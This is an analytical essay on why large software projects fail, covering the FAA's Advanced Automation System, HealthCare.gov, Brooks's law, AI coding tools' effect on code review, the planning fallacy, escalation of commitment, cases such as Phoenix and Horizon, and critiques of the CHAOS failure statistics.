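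Cost per line rises with size only if the exponent *b* is greater than 1. Boehm used 1.05 for small teams doing familiar work, so a project ten times larger would cost only 12 per cent more per line. Other researchers found no consistent increase in their own data, and in 2002 Barbara Kitchenham published a paper examining why researchers disagreed. It is therefore plausible that larger projects cost more per line, but less certain than the formula suggests.

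### The FAA's Advanced Automation System

In the early 1980s the FAA introduced the Advanced Automation System, a plan to replace the computers, software and controllers' workstations in airport towers, in the facilities that guide aircraft near airports, and in the "en-route" centres that handle them in between. IBM and Hughes Aircraft produced competing designs from 1984, and IBM won the main contract, then valued at $3.5 billion, in July 1988. *Advance Automation System* (1998), an audit by the US transport department's Office of Inspector General, reports that the FAA expected the whole programme to cost $4.8 billion.

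The software had to carry out hundreds of functions within seconds, and to detect its own failures and recover from them without losing data. The FAA also required key systems to work 99.99999 per cent of the time, which allows about three seconds of failure a year.

The FAA kept changing its requirements for the system. Li (1994), in *Advanced Automation System*, told Congress on GAO's behalf that the FAA originally planned to merge more than 230 control facilities into 23, and that the software had to support this. In 1993 the FAA decided to merge only a few. One segment of the system then had to be redesigned to stand alone instead of leading to a combined one, at an estimated cost of $100 million. Controllers had long used paper strips to track flights, and years into the contract the FAA still had not settled the format of the electronic strips that would replace them. It also had not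 decided how to keep the system running during software upgrades, and the proposed solutions would cost about $350 million.

GAO's *Air Traffic Control* reports that the new en-route workstations were ten months behind schedule after eight months of work, mainly because of unresolved requirements and poor estimates. The delay was later revised to thirteen months. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1991) reports that by March 1991 the FAA had modified the contract 63 times, adding about $242 million. By June 1994 it had made more than 300 modifications. SEBoK's *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)*, an entry in a systems engineering reference work, counts over 500 changes to the workstation requirements in 1990 alone. It gives the $242 million as the cost of rewriting 150,000 lines of code, but that would be about $1,600 a line, roughly twice what the same entry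 says the FAA paid, so GAO's explanation that the money went to contract modifications is more likely.

By 1994 the programmers had, on average, rewritten every line of the workstation software once. IBM had about 2,100 open fault reports. In one test the software ran for 49 hours on 62 consoles, longer than the test required, but the contract called for 210 consoles running continuously. An FAA task force put the likely final cost at $6.9 billion and expected the workstations to be more than four years late.

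The FAA broke up the system, though people often describe it as cancelled. In June 1994 the agency terminated two of the five segments, and a few years later it dropped the one for airport towers. Another segment, a fairly simple replacement for communications equipment, was already working. The en-route workstations survived in a reduced form that was allowed five minutes of downtime a year. The DOT Office of Inspector General estimated that the FAA had spent about $2.6 billion, excluding the cost of its own staff, and lost about $1.5 billion of it. Nobody had kept proper accounts of what the FAA reused, so the auditors relied on the judgement of officials who knew the programme.

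One figure in the accounts supports the view that coordination was to blame. Of the $1.5 billion that the FAA paid under the main contract, $676 million, or 45 per cent, went on programme management and systems engineering that the contractor had not charged to any one segment. Some of this was real design work, so not all of it was the cost of keeping people informed. Even so, it was a lot to spend on coordinating five segments when only one was finished.

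The smaller successors did better, but not in every case. In 1998 the reduced en-route system was within budget and on schedule, while a separate system for the facilities near airports was running at least six months late. The FAA had relaxed its requirements as well as divided up the work, so the improvement can't all be due to size. The auditors also blamed the FAA for supervising IBM poorly and for starting production while much of the research was unfinished.

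### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov is the website where Americans in most states buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency that runs large public insurance programmes, was in charge of building it. The HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the US health department, counted 60 contracts with 33 companies for the project.

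In 2010 a small team had successfully built a much simpler site, for browsing insurance plans, in three months for about $17 million. Officials later told the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017) that this success may have led them to underestimate the full site. It had to check people's identity, income and citizenship against other agencies' records, work out their subsidies, and enrol them with private insurers.

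Projects with many suppliers usually have a *systems integrator*, an organisation responsible for making the parts work together. CMS thought it was filling this role itself, but few of its staff had experience with a project that large. It had also put the people writing the rules for the insurance market in one division and those overseeing the software in another.

The resulting failure closely fits Conway's argument. A company called QSSI built the system for creating accounts. It expected people to be able to view insurance plans without an account, and planned its capacity accordingly. But CMS postponed the feature for anonymous shoppers, which would have needed an account anyway, and QSSI did not know that every visitor would have to go through its system. One official compared the result to a one-lane ramp onto a major highway.

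The site opened on 1 October 2013. It faced 250,000 simultaneous users, five times as many as expected, and began to fail within two hours. Six people managed to choose a plan that day. The programmers had to fix the account system before they could properly see serious faults in the main software behind it. In some cases that software queried the database more than a hundred times when one or two queries would have been enough.

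In August CMS had already more than doubled its technical staff on the project, with nearly all the new staff moved from other work, but the launch still failed. It brought in more people after the launch, and within two months the site worked. The site was functioning 42 per cent of the time in early November and over 90 per cent at the end of the month. By 28 December about 1.2 million people had chosen a plan.

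This is only an apparent counterexample to Brooks's law, because the second group of newcomers did a different job. A small team of engineers from technology companies helped find faults and organise each day's work, while the existing staff and contractors still did much of the repair. CMS hired QSSI as systems integrator and moved the work to a single command centre, where people from different employers sat together. It also chose to repair the existing code instead of starting again, and postponed a planned site for small businesses by a year. Brooks had recommended cutting the task in this way. The newcomers seem to have saved more coordination work than they created.

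The repair was expensive. CMS had estimated the six most important contracts at $464 million, but by early 2014 it put them at $824 million, 1.8 times as much. For the main software, the figure rose to 3.6 times the estimate. Some of the increase paid for tasks that CMS had added since signing the contracts.

HealthCare.gov had other problems besides its size. The law fixed the deadline, officials were still settling policy in the summer before the launch, and the auditors considered the lack of a clear leader the most serious failing. A defender of Brooks could answer that a small project can manage without a clear leader for longer than a large one can.

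### Modular design and frequent releases

Many software engineers think Brooks's problem is largely solvable. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas proposed dividing a program into modules, each hiding decisions its makers may want to change. Other programmers need to know only the module's *interface*, meaning the requests it accepts and the results it returns. A team that stores customer records could then switch to a different database without telling anybody, provided the interface stayed the same. In 1975 Brooks thought programmers should be able to see the details of one another's work, but in the 1995 edition of the book he wrote that Parnas had been right.

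Frequent releases also help, because people who combine their work every few days or weeks discover that two pieces don't fit while there is still little to redo. Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers, uses both methods. Well over a thousand programmers, most of whom have never met, contribute to each new version of its core, which appears every nine or ten weeks. They send their changes to the person who looks after the relevant part of the system, who passes them on.

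Linux shows that a very large software effort can work, so size alone doesn't make failure inevitable. But Linux had some advantages over the FAA's system. It began as a small program that worked, and grew as people wanted more from it. No law fixed its release date, and its maintainers can leave out a feature that isn't ready.

Modules also help much less when nobody knows where to draw the boundaries between them. The FAA's limit of three seconds of downtime a year applied to key systems as a whole, so programmers could not confine it to one module. When the agency dropped its plan to merge facilities, it changed what the modules were for.

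HealthCare.gov used a version of frequent releases. Its main contractor, CGI Federal, worked in short "sprints", often of two weeks, each meant to produce something that people could test. But CMS, the federal agency in charge, often failed to define what it wanted at the start of a sprint and changed its mind during it, which the method seemed to permit. CGI Federal also built some pieces that depended on earlier ones officials had not yet settled. Frequent releases make changes easier, so people may make more of them.

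### What AI coding tools have changed

By 2026, AI tools could write much of the code in a project. If fewer people can produce the same program, fewer pairs of people should need to coordinate, and the problem Brooks described should shrink. But two studies published that year suggest that the tools had so far sped up writing code much more than the work that follows it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure of output was the number of *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared program that colleagues normally check before accepting. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

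The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's share of this increase, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The effect could be larger, since better tools may also have helped everyone at once, but some of their other methods gave smaller estimates. The pull requests also got larger, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

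The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but that measure misses faults that take months to appear.

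*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites earlier data that support the same conclusion. The data cover more than 10,000 developers and come from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests, but they also spent 91 per cent more time on review and had 9 per cent more bugs.

The second study, by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, tracked software through to release, using data on more than 100,000 developers who use the code-sharing site GitHub. Eastwood describes it in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone on a task brought it to 180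 per cent. Yet developers started only 50 per cent more projects and made only 30 per cent more releases. The release figure excludes the agents that work alone, so the fairest comparison is probably between 140 and 30 per cent.

Brooks's old scheduling rule makes this gap less surprising. It allotted a third of the time to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. If AI eliminated coding time and changed nothing else, a project would take five-sixths as long, and a team could finish 20 per cent more projects. The actual increase in releases was somewhat higher, so the tools may have helped with testing and planning too, or modern developers may divide their time differently.

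Demirer and colleagues also found many more new apps in the main app stores since early 2025, but no matching rise in downloads or reviews. Faster coding does not help with Wave's problem, which was attracting users.

The tools in both studies are improving quickly, and the bottleneck may ease if people come to trust automated review. The figures from He and colleagues also come from a company with generous budgets and a lot of new code. In the company's older code, the gain from AI was about 12 per cent and not statistically significant, compared with 44 per cent in newer code. Demirer suggests making teams smaller, which seems consistent with Brooks's views.

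If size and coordination are the main danger, a costly programme to build autonomous systems is likely to slow down as it adds staff and suppliers, with the worst delays coming when people combine or check separately built parts. Spending on computing power should do less harm than spending the same amount on more staff.

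## The view that optimism, incentives and bad governance are to blame

Auditors blamed both size and poor supervision for the troubles of the FAA's system and HealthCare.gov. Some researchers think poor supervision explains most of the trouble. In their view, large projects go wrong because the people in charge make overly optimistic forecasts, gain from hiding bad news, and have nobody above them willing to stop the work.

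Robert Charette has argued for two decades that the causes of failure are well known and mostly managerial. Managers can do something about nearly all of the dozen causes he listed in *Why Software Fails*, such as unrealistic goals and poor reporting of a project's status. In IEEE Spectrum's *Trillions Spent and Big Software Projects Are Still Failing* (2025), he wrote that global IT spending had risen from $1.7 trillion to $5.6 trillion a year in constant dollars since 2005, while success rates had not markedly improved. He attributed the overwhelming majority of failures to avoidable causes that people had been documenting for decades.

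The spending comparison is less damning than it sounds, because if spending triples and the success rate stays the same, buyers get roughly three times as much working software and three times as much waste. Trustworthy data on failures are also hard to find, as Charette's *Lessons From a Decade of IT Failures* acknowledged. In *How IT Managers Fail Software Projects*, Nielsen (2025) was astonished by another figure from the 2025 article, that operational software failures cost the United States $1.81 trillion in 2022, more than twice its defence budget. That is about a third of global IT spending, so it must include a great deal besides the price of the software.

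Research by Bent Flyvbjerg and Mark Keil helps explain how the managerial failures happen. Flyvbjerg studies very large projects of all kinds, from railways to software. Keil, of Georgia State University, studies why organisations keep paying for software projects that are going badly.

### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to forecast from the plan itself and ignore how similar efforts turned out. Kahneman had seen it while leading a group in Israel that was writing a school textbook on decision-making. Its members guessed that they would need between eighteen months and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how comparable groups had fared. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert had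 known this while making the same hopeful guess as everyone else. The group carried on anyway and took eight years.

Students were also too optimistic about their theses in a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross. The 37 students expected to take 34 days on average and took about 56. Even their average forecast for the case where everything went as badly as possible was too short, at 49 days.

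The mistake is easy to make because every part of the plan can look reasonable. A planner divides the job into steps and asks how long each will take if it goes normally. Suppose there are twenty steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of finishing on time, and a delay to any of them delays the project. If the delays are independent, the chance that the whole project finishes on time is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Earlier projects also tend to seem irrelevant, since each was late for some peculiar reason that probably won't happen again, even though something else will go wrong instead.

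### Forecasting from similar projects

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to start with the record of similar projects and only then consider the details of the new one. Flyvbjerg developed this into *reference-class forecasting*, which estimates a project's cost and time from those of similar finished projects.

For example, suppose a council's staff think a new payroll system will cost £20 million. They find ten finished payroll projects and work out the cost overrun of each. In order, these invented overruns are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.8 and 6.0. The council then decides how sure it wants to be of staying within its budget:

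| Chance of staying within budget | Overrun to allow for | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | £28 million |
| 80% | 2.0 | £40 million |
| 90% | 2.8 | £56 million |

The 80 per cent figure is 2.0 because eight of the ten projects cost no more than twice their estimates. The 50 per cent figure is halfway between the fifth and sixth projects' ratios of cost to estimate.

The average overrun depends heavily on which projects the council includes. All ten cost an average of 1.95 times their estimates, but this falls to 1.5 if the council leaves out the project that cost six times its estimate. Anyone who wants the payroll system approved will be able to find a reason to exclude that project.

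Even an honest forecast of this kind can be far too low. In 2004, the promoters of a planned Edinburgh tram line expected it to cost £320 million, and an early use of Flyvbjerg's method gave an 80 per cent chance of staying under £400 million. The line opened in 2014, shorter than planned, at a cost of £776 million. Inflation accounts for some of the difference but not most of it.

On average the method seems to do better than that. Jung Eun Park reported in 2021 that the typical overrun on British road projects fell from about 1.38 to 1.05 after the government adopted the method. However, a sponsor can reduce overruns just by raising its estimates, which saves no money on the project itself. An accurate estimate is useful mainly because it lets the sponsor turn down projects that aren't worth their real price. The method also relies on data from finished projects, and a research programme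 may not have any.

### Understating the cost to win approval

Reference-class forecasting is useful to people who want an accurate estimate. Flyvbjerg thinks that many sponsors and promoters don't want one, because an accurate estimate would stop their project. Suppose two departments compete for the same money, and each offers benefits worth £120 million. Department A gives its true cost, while Department B halves its own:

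| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | £100 million | £150 million |
| Stated cost | £100 million | £75 million |
| Benefit per pound, as stated | £1.20 | £1.60 |
| Benefit per pound, in reality | £1.20 | £0.80 |

Department B wins the funding, so the government pays for a project that loses money and rejects one that would have been worthwhile. Flyvbjerg calls this "survival of the unfittest". The officials who wrote the low estimate have often changed jobs by the time anyone discovers the real cost, and by then the government has spent too much to withdraw comfortably. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, acknowledged this in 2013 when he wrote that the first budget for civic projects is "really just a down payment".

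In 2002 Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten had cost more than estimated, the average overrun across all the projects was 28%, and the estimates had not improved in seventy years. They concluded that many of the forecasters had lied, because honest estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and forecasters would gradually learn from their mistakes.

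I think most of this evidence is also consistent with honest forecasting, since the planning fallacy pushes estimates in the same direction.

 

Competition can also produce low estimates, even if nobody is optimistic or dishonest. Suppose five firms estimate the cost of a job that will actually cost £10 million, and their errors are random, with a standard deviation of £2 million. The lowest estimate will be about £7.7 million on average. A customer who always picks the lowest will therefore find that jobs cost about 1.3 times the estimate, which is close to what Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui have objected that costs also rise because sponsors change a project's scope after the first estimate, as the partners in Confirm did.

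Interviews are better evidence of lying. Around 1990, the planning scholar Martin Wachs described engineers and consultants who said their superiors had made them revise forecasts until the numbers favoured the project. These accounts show that deliberate understatement happens, but not how often.

### Escalation of commitment

*Escalation of commitment* means continuing to fund a failing course of action because of what people have already spent or promised. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive who gives research money to one of a company's two divisions. Some chose the division themselves, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen it. When the division then did badly, students who had chosen it gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, compared with about $9 million from those who had inherited the choice.

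Keil found the same pattern in software. One computer company spent more than a decade on a program to help its sales staff put together orders, although few of them ever used it. In 2000 Keil, Joan Mann and Arun Rai published a survey of people who audit information systems, which suggested that 30 to 40 per cent of software projects escalate to some degree. One of the best predictors of escalation was how close to completion a project seemed, since software can seem nearly done for years and managers hate to abandon a project at that stage.

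The standard advice is to ignore money already spent and continue only if the finished system is worth more than the remaining cost. This doesn't help much if the cost estimates stay too low. Suppose a system would be worth £100 million and its sponsor expects to pay £60 million. After spending that, the sponsor is told the system needs another £50 million, and then another £40 million once that is spent. Continuing looks right each time, yet the sponsor ends up paying £150 million for something worth £100 million. A more careful sponsor would notice that the first two estimates were wrong and distrust the third.

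Sponsors can do this only if somebody tells them how the project is going. Keil and others have studied why staff keep quiet about trouble, and Birmingham City Council in England is a recent example. The council was replacing its finance and personnel software with an Oracle product. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council*, the external auditors found in 2025 that bad news was unwelcome or that officers felt uncomfortable passing it on. A steering committee approved the launch in April 2022. The Stack's *Cost of Birmingham's botched SAP to Oracle migration continues to balloon* notes that the council's suppliers had approved it too. Computer Weekly reported that the council would have no working finance system until at least 2026. The cost rose from £19 million to £144 million, about 7.6 times the original figure.

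### Four official investigations

Official investigators have examined each of the following systems in detail. The costs cover different things, so they are not comparable across rows.

| System | Early estimate | Later cost | Who bore most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FBI's Trilogy programme, including the Virtual Case File | $380 million | $581 million | Taxpayers, and agents who kept using paper files |
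| The English NHS's National Programme for IT | £12.4 billion | £9.8 billion, for much less than planned | Taxpayers, hospitals and some suppliers |
| Phoenix | C$310 million | At least C$2.2 billion in unplanned costs | Public servants |
| Horizon | About £1 billion | Over £1.7 billion in compensation alone | Sub-postmasters |

The Virtual Case File was supposed to let FBI agents share evidence and manage their cases on a computer. The US Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2005 that the FBI had hired a contractor, SAIC, before it knew what it wanted, and had then kept changing the requirements. The contract paid SAIC's costs but set no firm milestones or penalties for missing them. High turnover also weakened oversight. Trilogy, the wider programme, had fifteen key IT managers in about three years. The FBI refused the software SAIC delivered in December 2003, and abandoned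 the project in 2005 after spending about $170 million.

Its replacement, Sentinel, is a useful comparison because the same agency needed a similar system. Sentinel also fell behind under an outside contractor. In 2010 the FBI took over the work with a much smaller team that showed working software every two weeks. Agents began using the system in 2012, more than two years late, but it cost close to its budget. Better management seems to have helped, though Brooks could fairly argue that the smaller team did too.

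England's National Programme for IT began in 2002 and was meant to give every patient an electronic record. Officials divided the country into five regions and signed the main contracts by early 2004, before most of the doctors and hospitals that would use the systems had agreed to them. Hospitals worked in different ways, and many already had software they preferred to keep. Suppliers received most of their money only after delivering working systems, which protected taxpayers from some of the losses but also gave suppliers a reason to leave. Accenture gave up its two regions in 2006, and the NHS ended its contract with Fujitsu in 2008.

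The government announced in 2011 that it would dismantle the programme. Two years later, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee put the expected final cost at £9.8 billion. This was about 0.8 times the £12.4 billion that auditors had forecast in 2006, because the suppliers installed far fewer patient record systems than planned. Some parts worked, including a national network and a system for storing X-rays digitally, which hospitals were keen to have.

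Phoenix was part of a plan to centralise the pay of about 290,000 Canadian public servants and save C$70 million a year. According to a 2018 report by Canada's auditor general, IBM told officials in 2012 that the system would cost C$274 million to build, but they had only C$155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the executives in charge removed or postponed some functions, cut back testing and cancelled a pilot of Phoenix in one department. The government had also replaced about 1,200 pay advisers across the country with some 550 people in a single centre, many of them new to the work. It moved every department to Phoenix in two waves in early 2016, eight weeks apart, which left almost no time to learn from the first.

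A Senate committee estimated in 2018 that the unplanned costs would reach C$2.2 billion by 2023, about seven times the original budget. There is no agreed total to date, and adding the published figures for repairs, compensation and replacement would count some of the money twice, as BTW Media points out. The replacement, Dayforce, will cost more than C$4.2 billion, excluding the cost of moving departments to it, according to a preliminary estimate that a senator cited in the Senate of Canada's *Phoenix Pay System* (2026).

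The backlog of pay transactions has fallen by 412,000, or 65 per cent, since its peak in 2018, leaving about 222,000, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). In September 2025, when the backlog was slightly larger, it affected more than 133,000 employees, as Canadian HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce* notes. In January 2026 the department nevertheless cut about three years from the schedule for moving everyone to Dayforce. It reasonably wanted to avoid the cost and complexity of running two pay systems at once. But the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system* (2026) warns that the change leaves much less time to clear the backlog, and that old errors could end up in the new system.

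*Horizon* did the most serious harm of the four. Fujitsu supplied this accounting system to the British Post Office, which began installing it in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as self-employed agents, had to pay for any shortfall it showed. In 2015, a screen froze while one sub-postmistress was recording a transfer of £8,000. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000.

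Horizon handled most transactions correctly, but even rare faults would have been enough to ruin many people. If one in a thousand of about 18,000 branches had a false shortfall each week, there would be more than 900 false shortfalls a year. The Post Office kept insisting the system was reliable and prosecuted sub-postmasters for theft and false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon's data.

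In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, compared the Post Office's defence of the early Horizon system to "maintaining that the earth is flat". In 2025 a public inquiry led by Wyn Williams found that some Post Office staff had known, or should have known, that Horizon could make mistakes. The inquiry also heard that at least thirteen people may have killed themselves because of what happened.

By the end of July 2026, more than 13,300 claimants had received a total of about £1,666 million (UK government, *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026*, 2026). Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026) reported in October that the total had passed £1.7 billion, that 87 per cent of claims were settled, and that there would be an investigation into software the Post Office used before Horizon. In June 2026, MPs were still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment (Morning Star, *Ministers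 must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, 2026), and the Post Office had not yet signed part of the contract to replace Horizon (Computer Weekly, *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract*, 2026).

### Why known causes keep recurring

If the causes of failure are well known, it is strange that people keep repeating the same mistakes. In November 2026 Vermont extended a pause in an $80 million IT overhaul after an audit raised further concerns. A lawmaker complained that the state was doing this "over and over again" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Vermont's $80M IT overhaul pause lengthens as 'shocking' audit finds more concerns*).

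One reason is that the people making the decisions are often making them for the first time. A council might replace its finance system once in twenty years, by which time most of those who managed the last replacement have left. Another is that knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, as Kahneman's textbook group discovered. And if Flyvbjerg is right about incentives, some promoters understand the risks but expect other people to bear them.

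The known causes are also rather vague. People generally agree that a project should have clear requirements and enough testing, but it is much harder to say in advance how much testing is enough than to conclude after a failure that there was too little.

More oversight might help, but it can be hard to tell whether it is working. West Sussex County Council has been replacing its business software with Oracle's, and in 2025 The Register reported that the expected cost had risen from £2.6 million to about £40 million. The council's *Scrutiny Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) says that a committee of councillors examined the programme at every meeting to keep it on budget and on schedule, and that senior officers and cabinet members considered this a success. That is certainly better than what happened in Birmingham. But a project can keep to its latest budget even if that budget is about fifteen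 times the original, and the committee was supposed to hold to account the same officers and cabinet members who praised its work.

Successful projects often have the same faults. IBM underestimated the cost of OS/360 by a factor of four, but customers relied on the system for years. Sentinel succeeded despite being late, and HealthCare.gov recovered from a launch with no clear leader. Keil, Mann and Rai compared projects that escalated with projects that didn't, and their measures correctly classified more than 70 per cent of them. But the auditors who answered the survey already knew how each project had turned out, so hindsight may have affected their answers.

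Optimism is so common that it can't easily explain why some projects fail and others succeed. Responses to bad news vary more. Google stopped Wave within months of seeing poor results, and the FBI at least refused to accept the Virtual Case File. Phoenix's executives launched it despite warnings about the cost, and the Post Office prosecuted the people who reported problems. Bad governance therefore seems a better explanation for failure than optimism.

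This is also why Charette, in a 2025 article for IEEE Spectrum, tells anyone hoping that AI tools will soon fix large projects to "forget about it". He argues that these projects depend on trade-offs between engineering, money and office politics, and that past projects offer few examples of rational decisions for AI to learn from. AI tools have improved a lot since he wrote that, and could probably assemble a reference class or spot an implausible progress report with little effort. But IBM had already given Phoenix's executives a more realistic price, and the executives chose to cut the system to fit the budget.

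If optimism, incentives and bad governance are the main danger, costly programmes to build autonomous systems will repeatedly miss their announced deadlines and exceed their budgets, and sponsors will keep funding them after evidence suggests they are failing. The worst harm should occur where developers can dismiss reports of faults and other people bear the consequences.

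## The view that failure is overcounted or worth its price

Charette's complaint that success rates have barely improved in twenty years depends on those rates having been measured accurately. Many of the alarming figures come from the CHAOS reports, surveys by an American research firm called the Standish Group, and several researchers think those surveys are badly flawed. Other sceptics accept that many projects fail, but argue that the few that do extremely well justify the failures. Either claim could be true without the other.

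### The CHAOS reports

The Standish Group's *CHAOS* (1995) drew on a 1994 survey of 365 IT executives, whose answers covered 8,380 applications. It sorted projects into three categories:

| Category | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | Finished on time and on budget, with every feature originally specified | 16.2% |
| Challenged | Finished and working, but late, over budget and with fewer features | 52.7% |
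| Failed (or "impaired") | Cancelled during development | 31.1% |

Taken literally, these definitions have no category for a project that finished on time and on budget but lacked one feature, though Standish probably counted such a project as challenged.

Standish also predicted that American companies and government agencies would spend $81 billion on cancelled projects in 1995. That is about a third of the $250 billion a year that it said the country spent on developing software. Standish therefore seems to have assumed that a cancelled project costs about as much as any other, although one stopped after two months costs much less.

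The Standish report's best-known figure is an average cost overrun of 189 per cent. *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns* (Jørgensen and Moløkken, 2006) pointed out that Standish had described this figure inconsistently. Projects might have cost 2.89 times their estimates, or only 1.89 times, which is an overrun of 89 per cent. The original report supports the lower number. According to its text, almost a third of troubled projects had overruns of 150 to 200 per cent, but its table puts only 10 per cent of them between 101 and 200 per cent, and 30 per cent between 51 and 100 per cent. The two agree only if the text gives the whole cost as a percentage of the estimate. The midpoints of the table's bands also give an average overrun of roughly 94 per cent, even if the worst group overran by only 400 per cent.

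An overrun of 1.9 would still be unusually high. Jørgensen and Moløkken found three other North American surveys, from 1984 to 1992, with average overruns of 1.33 or 1.34. When they asked Standish how it had chosen its projects, it replied that telling them would be like giving away its business. They found a later edition of the report in which Standish said it had contacted a random sample of executives and asked them "to share failure stories". If Standish chose its projects this way, that would help explain the high failure rate.

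The average overrun Standish reported then fell from 189 per cent in 1994 to 142 in 1996, 69 in 1998 and 43 in 2002. Companies are unlikely to have become so much better at estimating in eight years, and a gradual shift towards surveying more typical projects would produce the same trend. Standish had doubts too. According to InfoQ, a news site for software developers, it left its 1996 survey unpublished while it investigated why cancellations had risen to 40 per cent as overruns fell.

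None of this proves that the 1994 figures were wrong, because only Standish has the data. But people have relied on them, sometimes to excuse bad work. The Norwegian researchers found one report that described a project costing about two and a half times its estimate as not that bad, because the industry average was worse.

### How the definition rewards padded estimates

A better sample would not have fixed Standish's definition of success. Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, object that it measures only how a project compares with its own forecast, and that it penalises errors in just one direction. Suppose two teams build identical payroll systems:

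| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | £10 million | £20 million |
| Actual cost | £10.5 million | £18 million |
| Error in the estimate | 5% too low | 11% too high |
| Standish category | Challenged | Successful |

Under Standish's definition, only Team B succeeded, even though Team A made the more accurate forecast and delivered the same system for £7.5 million less. A manager whose bonus depended on that definition would have a reason to double every estimate.

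Even honest forecasters would do badly by this standard. If an organisation's forecasts are too high as often as they are too low, it will meet each target (budget, deadline and promised features) half the time. If the three were independent, only 12.5 per cent of projects would succeed. Late projects also tend to go over budget, so the real figure would probably be higher, but it could not exceed 50 per cent. Standish's 16.2 per cent is within that range.

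Eveleens and Verhoef applied the definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and concluded that the results did not at all reflect what had happened in those organisations. They also argued that averaging success rates across companies is meaningless, because some companies habitually forecast high and others low.

Software estimates are still often too low. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen found that 60 to 80 per cent of projects took more work or time than planned, and that the average overrun was 30 to 40 per cent. Honest errors in both directions would not produce that pattern. But overruns of this size are a much more ordinary problem than the one Standish described.

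### What other surveys found

Khaled El Emam and Güneş Koru surveyed IT departments around the world in 2005 and again in 2007, receiving 232 responses the first time and 156 the second. The cancellation rate was 15.5 per cent in 2005 and 11.5 per cent in 2007, half of Standish's figure or less. Gamage (2017) reproduces these rates in *The risk factors affecting to the software quality failures in Sri Lankan Software industry*. The apparent improvement could easily be chance, since the 2007 rate is based on only 18 cancelled projects.

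El Emam and Koru asked about user satisfaction, product quality and productivity as well as budget and schedule. They rated between 48 and 55 per cent of delivered projects as successful and between 17 and 22 per cent as failures. Counting cancellations, between about a quarter and a third of all projects failed. The failure rate depends heavily on the criterion used. In preliminary results from the 2005 survey, published by the consultancy Cutter Consortium, half the projects failed on budget and 55 per cent on schedule, but only 27 per cent failed to satisfy the customer. El Emam and Koru's paper, *A replicated survey of IT software project failures* (2008), concludes that the software crisis is "perhaps exaggerated" but that the failure rate is still arguably high for an applied discipline.

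Some samples show higher cancellation rates. *A study in project failure*, published by BCS, the British professional body for computing, found that 51 of 214 information systems projects in the European Union, or 24 per cent, were cancelled between 1998 and 2005. About 44 per cent of these projects were worth more than €10 million, so they may not be comparable with the ones in El Emam and Koru's surveys.

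In *Information systems project success surveys*, Loureiro, Gomes and colleagues compared 28 surveys from the past thirty years. Among those using Standish's categories, Standish's own never found more than 39 per cent of projects successful, while nearly all the others found more than 40 per cent. The exception was a British survey from 2003, which counted only 16 per cent as successful. The average cost overrun in that survey was 1.18, and companies had abandoned only 9 per cent of the projects, so most of the "unsuccessful" ones must have missed some target but still gone into use.

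The newest figures don't settle how often projects fail. Standish's 2020 report classed 31 per cent of projects as successful, 50 per cent as challenged and 19 per cent as failed. Arcidiacono (2026), in *Comparative research on IT project failure rates*, gives the same percentages for 2020 to 2024 and interprets them as stagnation, but they may be the 2020 figures repeated. A 2021 survey of 320 projects in Turkey, not all of them in software, used similar categories and found that 48 per cent were successful and 7 per cent failed.

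Varajão and Trigo's survey of 193 project managers found far better results. About 90 per cent rated their project above the middle of the scale, and 82 per cent said the client was still using what they had delivered. In 86 per cent of cases the client had since paid for support, maintenance or another project, which is harder to dismiss as a manager's flattering opinion. However, the survey asked about each manager's last *completed* project, so it left out cancelled projects and undercounted failures. Standish may have overcounted them because it asked for failures.

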